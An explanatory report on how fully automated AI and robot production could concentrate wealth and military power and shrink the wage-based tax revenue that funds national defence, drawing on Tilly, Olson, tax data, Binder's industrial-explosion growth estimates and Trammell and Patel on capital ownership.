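# Control of automated production, the concentration of wealth and military power, and the loss of the tax base that funds national defence

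## The link between production, taxes and armed force

Modern states pay for armies, courts, schools and pensions mostly out of taxes, and the largest share of those taxes comes from people's work. States have also needed people to fight, and in the great wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries they enlisted a large part of their populations. Because governments depended on ordinary people for taxes and soldiers, those people had some power over their rulers. Automated production, in which AI and robots do nearly all the work, including building more machines, could weaken both forms of dependence at once. Whoever controlled the machines might gain wealth and armed force while governments lost the revenue they now draw from wages.

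*Capital* means the machines, buildings, chips, software and other produced assets that firms use in production, and the wealth that people invest in them. Economists divide national income into the *labour share*, which goes to workers, and the *capital share*, which goes to owners of capital. A *tax base* is the income, spending or property that a government taxes, such as wages for a payroll tax or shop sales for a sales tax. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost.

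The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Others may own weapons or hire guards, but only with the state's permission. In practice, states hold this monopoly to varying degrees. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe the British East India Company, a trading firm that by the nineteenth century had a private army, a governance structure and its own tax collection.

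### Why states compel people to pay for defence

Economists use national defence as the standard example of a *public good*, one that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. An army that keeps invaders out of a city protects every household in it, including those that refused to contribute. Protecting one household also doesn't leave less protection for the others.

Voluntary payments fund too little defence because each contributor receives only a small share of the benefit. In a town of 1,000 households where each extra £1 of defence brings £3 of benefit, spread evenly, a household that gives £1 gets back 0.3p. It does better to keep its money and rely on its neighbours. Every household can reason the same way, so the town ends up with little or no defence, although everyone would gain from having it. More generally, defence spending is efficient up to the point where the last pound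 brings £1 of benefit in total to the people it protects. A self-interested contributor stops much earlier, when the last pound brings £1 of benefit to that contributor alone.

States deal with the problem by making payment compulsory. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, defines taxes in *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) as compulsory payments to government. It calls them "unrequited" because the benefits a person receives are not normally in proportion to what that person pays.

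The free-rider argument weakens when one party has a very large stake. If a single owner held half the property in the town and received half the benefit of its defence, each £1 the owner spent on defence would return £1.50 to the owner, who would then buy some voluntarily. The other households would be protected without paying, but they would have no say over what the guards defended first or whose orders the guards took.

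### How rulers came to tax, and why they protected taxpayers

The American sociologist Charles Tilly explained European states as a by-product of war. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compared rulers to racketeers who sell protection, except that rulers enjoy legitimacy. A prince who wanted to defeat his rivals needed money for soldiers and guns. To raise it, he needed assessors, collectors and a treasury, and he had to disarm the lords at home who kept their own troops. Merchants and landowners could hide their wealth, refuse to pay or revolt, so the prince granted them courts, rights and representative assemblies in exchange for regular payment. His better-funded army then forced neighbouring princes to do the same.

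Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, takes the essay's central insight to be that central power with stable funding came out of rulers' efforts to fight effectively among strong competitors, and that nobody set out to build a state.

The size of the administration a ruler needed to support an army depended partly on how easily the economy could be taxed. Prussia had few resources that were easy to tax and built a very large administration, while England could draw on a commercial economy with a smaller one. Tilly also described cases where the bargain never formed. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century received weapons and military training from foreign patrons. Their rulers had less need to bargain at home, and their armies often grew strong relative to every other institution in the country. Tilly offered the racket analogy for Europe over the past few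 centuries, not as a law of history, but these later cases are directly relevant to automation because their rulers obtained force without having to ask their own people for it.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) reached a related conclusion from the ruler's incentives alone by contrasting two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so nobody in his path has a reason to plant or build. A "stationary bandit" settles, drives off other thieves and takes a regular share of what people produce as a tax, so he gains when they produce more.

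Suppose people would produce 100 units of output without any tax, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a tax rate *t*, the ruler collects 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*). His revenue is zero at a rate of 0% and at 100%, where nobody works. It peaks at 25 units at a rate of 50%, so he has no reason to tax more than that. A ruler who takes half of all output also has a reason to spend on roads and public order, as long as each unit he spends adds more than two units to output, because he collects half of the increase. Olson called this stake in the output of the whole domain an "encompassing interest".

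An autocrat's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Olson observed that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in the time he has left. The theory also implies that a majority will tax more lightly than a secure autocrat, as Dourado explains in *An Olsonian puzzle*. Members of a majority earn incomes of their own, so they lose as earners some of what they gain from the tax.

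A weak point in Olson's argument is its assumption that rulers want to maximise revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Stalin and Mao may instead have been maximising personal power, or something stranger. He added that a ruler with a lot to lose may resist liberalisation more strongly, for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him. It is safest to treat the model as an account of one incentive among several.

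In Olson's account, a ruler cares about his subjects only so far as they produce output. If machines produced nearly everything, the same reasoning would lead him to protect the machines, and their owners if he needed their cooperation. In Tilly's account, taxpayers won concessions because they could withhold resources that rulers needed. People whose work added little to output would have less to withhold.

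### Where the money comes from now

How much governments rely on taxing work varies considerably between countries. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. They count payroll taxes, which bring in about 36% of the total, and most of the individual income tax, which brings in about 49%. Roughly a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income, and the rest adds about 39% of total revenue to labour's share. The estimate includes taxes on retirement income as well as wages, so the share from current work is somewhat smaller.

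More recent receipts give nearly the same result. Of the $5,235 billion in federal receipts in fiscal year 2025, individual income taxes supplied $2,656 billion and payroll taxes $1,748 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). With the same one-fifth deduction, labour's share is 74%. Corporate income taxes brought in $452 billion, about half of the $868 billion that the Defense Department spent on military activities that year. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, income and payroll taxes were higher than a year earlier and corporate taxes were lower, according to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

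State and local governments in the US rely more on property and sales taxes than the federal government does. If labour also supplies four fifths of their income tax, its share of tax revenue falls to about 55% when all levels of government are counted. The federal figure matters more for defence, because the federal government funds the armed forces.

Other rich countries rely more on consumption taxes, especially value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales that every OECD country except the United States levies. The OECD figures below cover all levels of government. The first five columns are percentages of total tax revenue in 2023, and the last is total tax revenue as a percentage of GDP in 2024.

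| | Personal income | Social security contributions | Corporate income | Property | Consumption | Total, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 25.6 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 30.2 | 34.4 |
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| Chile | 9.3 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 6.5 | 54.2 | 20.5 |
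| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 31.2 | 34.1 |

Personal income tax falls on dividends and rents as well as wages, but international revenue statistics mostly record it as one total. The OECD (2025) has split the revenue by source of income for 29 countries, and employment was the largest source in every one. On average, income tax on employment raised 6.0% of GDP, against 1.2% from pensions and benefits, 0.9% from self-employment and 0.5% from capital income. Social security contributions and payroll taxes add about 9.3% of GDP across the OECD as a whole. Together with income tax on employment, they come to about 15% of GDP, a little under half of all tax revenue. This sum is rough because the two samples differ. It probably understates how much governments depend on work, because people also pay most of their VAT out of wages.

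### The forecast of 1997

Fear of losing the tax base predates modern AI. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg argued that the size of states depends on the costs and rewards of violence. A government can tax or seize factories and mines because they stay in one place, but they thought it would be unable to reach wealth held as encrypted data. They predicted that the most productive people would earn and keep their money online, in digital currencies, and live wherever taxes were lowest. Governments would have to compete for them as customers, and the welfare state would lose its funding.

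Digital currencies have arrived, but the predicted collapse in state revenue has not happened so far. Average tax revenue in the OECD was 33.0% of GDP in 1999, then the highest on record, and reached a new record of 34.1% in 2024. Corporate taxes, which should be the easiest for mobile businesses to escape, rose from between 8% and 9% of tax revenue in the decades up to 2003 to 11.9% in 2023. Income tax on capital grew relative to GDP in 22 of 28 countries between 2011 and 2023. In the United States, however, total tax revenue fell from 28.3% of GDP in 2000 to 25.6% in 2024. National totals also do not show how much the very richest individuals pay, so the forecast may hold for some of them.

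One likely reason is that mobile millionaires pay only a minority of all tax. Most workers live near their jobs, and employers withhold the tax before paying them, so they cannot easily avoid it. When governments needed more revenue, they turned to these workers. The OECD (2025) reported that the record of 2024 came largely from labour taxes. Income tax revenue rose relative to GDP in 28 of 36 countries, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour, and social security contributions rose in 26. (According to the OECD's *Personal and property taxes*, "labour taxes" include all personal income tax, so a little of this is tax on investments.) States have thus maintained their revenue in the internet age by relying on the tax base that automation would shrink.

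The AI versions of the argument, from 2025 and 2026, do not depend on anyone fleeing. In Korinek and Lockwood's fiscal version, AI first displaces workers while people remain the main consumers. In a later and more speculative stage, AI systems run companies on their own and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants, which leaves little wage income, consumption or taxable profit. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more concerned with power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who leads that many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce would not have to. Two other works of 2025, on the "intelligence curse" and on "gradual disempowerment", discuss whether states would go on serving citizens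 they no longer needed.

In one respect, governments can reach the owners of AI more easily than the tax exiles Davidson and Rees-Mogg described in 1997. AI owners' wealth depends on large data centres that need heavy connections to the electricity grid. Singh and Reuel cite a projection that data centres worldwide will use around 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the earlier level, and point out that a state could cut an AI company off from the grid, or threaten to. Davidson and Rees-Mogg would have recognised data centres as the old industrial kind of wealth, which governments knew how to tax.

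### The threat as a chain

Put together, the argument has seven links:

1. AI and robots take over most production.
2. Ownership of the machines concentrates in a few people, companies or countries.
3. Wages shrink as a part of national income, and revenue from wage taxes shrinks with them.
4. Replacement taxes fail, or come too late.
5. Defence and public services run short of money, or come to depend on a few owners.
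6. Armed forces no longer need large numbers of soldiers.
7. Governments lose reasons to answer to their citizens.

Each link can fail separately. Automation may stall, or parliaments may change the tax system in time. Pension funds and small shareholders may own much of the machinery, or competition may pass most of the gains to customers as lower prices. Hadshar thinks the danger is among the most pressing in the world, but still lists ways it might never arise: many companies could reach the frontier of AI, laggards could catch up, and wide access to good models could even out differences between people. A long chain can also be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If every link had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all seven would hold about 8% of the time.

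That figure would understate the danger because some of the links do harm without the rest. A government could automate its army while wages were high and rising, so the sixth link could hold even if the third failed. The seventh can hold even if the fourth fails and the government has ample revenue. In Hadshar's illustrative scenario, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032. The government then relies on a few companies for most of its money, which gives them the hold over it that taxpaying workers used to have.

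## How fast automated production could grow

Labour limits growth today because firms cannot manufacture workers the way they manufacture machines. A workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes gains little from an eleventh lathe, since nobody is free to run it. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes how standard growth models apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Output pays for new capital, which raises output, but each addition raises it by less. Long-run growth must therefore come from more workers and better technology. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

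In Tom Davidson's account, more output once supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Growth in world output rose from about 0.3% a year in 1400 to 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, however, people had fewer children as they grew richer, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Robots that could build robots would restore the loop, because more output would again produce more labour. A robot also takes far less time to make than a worker takes to grow up.

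### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast such an economy could grow. Binder assumed that AGI exists and can operate robots, and that no other technology improves.

The calculation starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The most recent detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

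In the technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder then replaces each industry's employees with robot bodies and computing that the industry buys. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs day and night. A computer server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and does the thinking of about 130 people.

The last step is to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, which the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute. Suppose there is only one product, and each $1 of yearly output requires 80 cents of installed equipment, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment. That leaves 40 cents to invest, so the stock of equipment can grow by 40/80, or 50%, a year. Growing continuously at that rate, it doubles in about 1.4 years (0.69 divided by the growth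 rate).

With hundreds of products, the same balance has to hold for each one:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *Ax* is what production uses up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gKx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The von Neumann rate is the highest *g* that some mix of industries can sustain. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states the condition that the total output of each good must be at least the growth factor times its total input.

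Binder found that the US economy of 2017, with robots in place of workers, could double its physical output roughly every year. Ten such doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold. With construction delays, a doubling would take well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Output now takes decades to double, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would also be useless today without workers to staff them.

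The growth rate of automated production depends on how hard plants run and how much output is reinvested in growth. The table draws on the technical series, including *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. "Emergency hours" means running plants about as hard as their owners could in an emergency.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Present operating hours, everything reinvested | 1.2 years |
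| Emergency hours, everything reinvested | 10.5 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years |
| The same, with a little over half of output reinvested | 2.2 years |
| Production methods redesigned for robots, everything reinvested | 4 to 8 months |

The 20-month figure appears to leave out construction delays, since halving the growth rate in the second row gives 21 months. In the August article, Binder also plays down the cost of robots and chips, writing that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. In the technical version, that increase lengthens the doubling time at present operating hours from 1.2 years to just over two, a sizeable effect, though growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

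The redesign in the last row removes offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, and uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It also revives old methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton and so would be more economical if robot labour were cheap. Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms kept replacing workers with machinery. The estimate in this row is the least certain, partly because Binder assumes that AGI eliminates all construction delays from permits and regulation.

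Delays also reduce growth more when growth is faster. If capital could reproduce itself at a rate *a* without delay, a wait of *T* years before new equipment starts work lowers growth to the rate *g* that solves *g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*). With *a* at 80% a year and a wait of one year, growth is 49%. Doubling *a* to 160% raises growth only to 75%.

### Why physical output and not GDP

Binder counts goods and does not convert them into GDP, which adds up output at market prices. If robots made a thousand times as many electric motors and each motor sold for a thousandth of the current price, the total value of motor production would not change. Work that people want humans to do, such as singing or babysitting, would become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

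Physical output is the better measure for military power, because the number of drones and shells matters more than their price. But governments tax income and sales, which are measured in money and might not double every year even if the output of machines did.

### A robot that pays for itself

Binder's simplest example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot earns back its price in 30,000 ÷ 30 = 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks of continuous work. This assumes the robot works as fast and as well as the person and never stops for repairs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated a payback time of just under six months for a robot priced at $100,000.

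The six-week payback is much shorter than the one-year doubling time because robots are a small part of what a growing economy needs. They also have to build the mines, power stations and factories that supply them. Their work would not stay worth $30 an hour either, because as robots multiplied, competition would push the price of their labour towards its cost, which Binder puts at roughly 8% of present wages. The six-week payback applies to the first capable robots, which is why investors would rush to build them.

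### Getting there from today's economy

An economy growing at the maximum rate would consist mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. Today's economy produces mainly consumer goods and services, and has few of the machine tools needed to make more machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition between the two with an imaginary planner who keeps consumption at its present level and invests the rest in the industries that speed up growth most.

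In this model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity output takes longest to double, because the industry is already large and each new power station needs a lot of capital. It doubles in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run at emergency hours. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because there is a limit to how fast the factories that make capital goods can expand.

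Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. Binder thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The planner in the model coordinates every industry perfectly, but real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others, so four years to the first doubling looks more like a fast case than a middle one.

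### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the same change into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked, while other AI systems reorganised whole factories. The two researchers multiply three gains: a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers displaced by AI move into manual jobs. They round the result to a tenfold rise in physical output.

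The tripling looks too high. Binder's third part reports that a US plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of the productivity spread between plants comes from things AI could supply, such as management and research.

The second stage is robot factories. US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running day and night under better management would shorten it to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar's result agrees with Binder's but isn't independent support for it, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach. They expect growth to accelerate from there, as experience makes robots cheaper to build. They estimate that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

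Nanotechnology, the third stage, would use atomic-scale machines, which could copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, by comparison with fruit flies, which can double in number in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can reproduce that quickly, but not that anyone could design machines that do so and also build everything else an economy needs.

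Davidson and Hadshar expect the automation of physical work to start later and move more slowly than the automation of cognitive work. Cognitive work produces documents and recordings that AI can learn from, while data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. AI technology also improves faster than robotics. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while the doubling time for robots is one to four years. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build a million robots.

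### What could hold growth back

The most serious objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that workers freed from every other task could take up the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But if they still had to do one task in three, production could only triple, which is less than two doublings. The displaced workers would also have to be able to do the remaining jobs, which might take years to learn. Binder expects that people would have automated the last tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold, but this is a forecast that the calculation doesn't establish.

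Many economists build this problem into their models. Jones and Tonetti use a production function in which a "constant elasticity of substitution" sets how far more of one task can make up for less of another. They fit their model to decades of US data and then simulate further automation by AI. When the elasticity is low, the scarcest tasks limit total output. If the elasticity is one half, tasks that only people can do have 5% of the weight, and workers don't move between tasks, then output rises about sevenfold when machines do the other tasks ten times as well. Even if machines did those tasks infinitely well, output would rise at most 20-fold. With a weight of 30% on human tasks, the limit is only 3.3-fold.

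Other models produce no ceiling. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms accumulate data that lets them automate more tasks, and the economy reaches full automation and unlimited output in finite time. But the proof treats all tasks as alike, so it leaves out the hard ones. Unlimited output is also physically impossible, so the result is more useful as a sign of where the feedback leads than as a forecast. Binder's calculation and models with hard tasks can both be right, because the calculation begins once machines can do every task that production requires, and the models are mostly about how long it takes to get there.

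Slow adoption is a better reason to expect rapid growth to start later than to expect growth to be slower. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one side points out that US growth stayed near 2% a year through electricity, the chemical revolution and computers. The other side replies that AI could substitute for human labour. Binder argues that adoption could delay an industrial explosion by a few years, which is little compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But those years could be very valuable to a government that has to rebuild its tax system.

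Raw materials would probably slow growth only a little at first. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in mining costs would matter little. Copper is among the harder cases. Miners dug ore containing roughly 2% copper in 1900 and dig ore containing about 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger would push them to ore near 0.15%, close to the point where extraction becomes vastly more expensive. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

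Energy is a bigger constraint. Building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust oil reserves, and burning enough coal to do it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. One reader objected that the four hours of battery storage in the first part of the series were not nearly enough for reliable solar power. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive.

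Another reader suggested that the most advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because their factories are complex and take years to expand. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital required, but had not studied the question in detail, so the objection remains unresolved.

Regulation could stop growth in any one place, but Binder argues that it could hardly stop growth everywhere, since robots banned in one US state would go to the next, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that allowed them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, likewise concludes that holding growth down by regulation would generally require lasting global coordination. Neither argument shows that any government would permit yearly doubling. Mines, power lines and factories need land and permits, and delays of two or three years on each project would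 slow growth considerably even without a ban.

Demand may also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. New products could increase demand further. Growth beyond that would need some other purpose, and one commenter on the series suggested an arms race, which has no natural limit.

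None of these replies shows that an industrial explosion will happen. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder's analyses show it is possible but thinks they are very little help in judging how likely it is. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report, called growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". The economists in a survey he cited all thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although nobody had prompted them to consider advanced AI. Binder thinks that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that this forecast may be correct.

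### Automation in late 2026

Automation of cognitive work is well ahead of automation of physical work, as Davidson and Hadshar expected. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI has begun to produce original proofs for long-standing problems in mathematics. AI agents are less reliable at open-ended jobs. Binder compares Claude, Anthropic's AI model, running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand. He has also tried without success to automate his own work.

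Factories have used robots for decades, mostly arms that repeat programmed movements. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million in operation worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). At that pace the stock doubles in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth. According to the IFR, South Korea is the most automated country, with 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about one for every eight.

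Humanoid robot shipments are growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Estimates vary widely. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half.

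Few of these humanoids do productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. On its figures, only about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in six months. Liao describes leading manufacturers using them on trial production lines.

Robot prices have already fallen into the range that Binder assumes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and UBTech launched a full-size model in June from 119,800 yuan, roughly $17,700, according to TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*. The UBTech launch met a cool reception, and one commenter dismissed the robot as an expensive chat companion. The six-week payback requires a machine that can replace a worker, and no company yet sells one at these prices.

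Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, but they lack the dexterity and judgement to do all of a manual worker's tasks reliably without supervision. Binder expects advanced AI to solve these problems, since people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled jobs such as surgery and underwater construction. This suggests that control is a bigger obstacle than hardware, although a surgical robot costs far more than $30,000.

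*From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, forecasts that humanoid robot shipments will exceed 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean growth of nearly 95% a year. But people would still build most of those robots, in an economy that runs on human labour, so the forecast gives little evidence of how fast robots could multiply on their own. It is also far below the tens of millions that Binder's model reaches within a few years of AGI.

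## How ownership of machines could concentrate wealth

Whether automated production makes a few people enormously rich or nearly everyone richer depends on how much of national income goes to the owners of capital and on how widely people own it. Narrow ownership has little effect on inequality when the asset earns little. Two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, according to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), but carrots bring in too little money to affect the distribution of income. Conversely, capital could earn all of a country's income without causing inequality if every citizen held the same number of shares in everything.

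### How easily machines replace workers

The *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour measures how readily firms switch from one to the other. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use 2% more machinery per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, because an extra machine is of little use without someone to run it.

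A standard production function with a constant elasticity shows what this does to incomes:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, σ is the elasticity, and *a* sets the weight of capital. If competition pays each worker and each machine what it adds to output, capital income divided by labour income equals *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^ρ.

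Suppose labour starts with two thirds of income, so that the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05, which raises labour's share of income to 1/1.05, or 95%. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.58, which lowers labour's share to 1/2.58, or 39%.

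| Elasticity | Labour share | Output | Wages | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 67% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 39% | 3.0 times | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |

Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. In the top row, the owners have ten times as many machines but only a fifth of their former income. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of desert oases who keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp and nobody will pay much for water.

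Most evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. But all these estimates come from economies in which production by machines still requires human labour.

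### Trammell and Patel's argument

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In his account, only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt this growth. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

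Trammell and Patel's first premise is that saving by the rich used to limit its own effect on inequality. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, just as extra hammers are worth less, and workers more, when there aren't enough workers to use them all. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

Full automation would end this correction, because robots would fill the labour shortage. Full automation here means that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Robots would then stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. No industry has reached this point yet. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a June 2026 interview, Trammell traced American computers and electronics back through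 their supply chains and found that about half of the income still goes to workers.

The owners at the start of this process would be a fairly small group. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

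People hold different mixes of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy. Trammell and Patel therefore think the income Gini could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

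Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return, so her fortune grows by 9% a year, and the other reinvests 20%, so his grows by 2%. After 50 years she has 74 times her original fortune and he has 2.7 times his, so she has about 28 times as much as he does. If capital returned 50% a year, which is conceivable in an economy that grows as fast as Binder calculates, the same gap would open in 12 years.

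Small differences in returns also add up. If both owners reinvested 90% but one earned 12% and the other 10%, the first would be 2.3 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Large investors can pay for better advice, and Piketty found that the biggest US university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can also buy into private companies, which often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to assets such as unpublished technology, which small investors cannot easily value.

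Trammell has since played down the problem of access. In the interview with Patel, he said that buying a share of the whole economy is "already not that hard" and that he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon. Anthropic later filed for a public offering and amended the filing in November 2026.

Inheritance matters more when people cannot earn a fortune by working. At present the young save part of their wages and have built up capital by retirement. If labour lost its value, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. An heir who squandered the money could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to families who started rich, saved the most, and took enough risk to grow their wealth without losing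 it all.

This last step requires some people to keep accumulating wealth for generations. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, objected in the interview that rich industrialists have usually ended up spending their money, often on libraries and other gifts that win admiration. Patel answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because their fortunes would outgrow all the others. Trammell added that such people have existed, but that their heirs or foundations spent the money. So the prediction depends partly on whether trusts, or much longer lives, could keep these fortunes from being spent.

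The argument also applies to inequality between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because imported machines and methods made their underused workers more productive. If labour no longer mattered, each country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Natural resources would do little to change this, since they earn only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

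### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share but doubts that it would reach 100%. He describes two ways labour's share could fall to zero. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital could grow without limit while labour kept some value.

In the first case, wages would fall to the cost of a robot that does the same work, which is low but not zero. Labour's share of income would approach zero only as the robots multiplied. Albrecht overstates the effect by writing that labour would be worthless however much capital there was.

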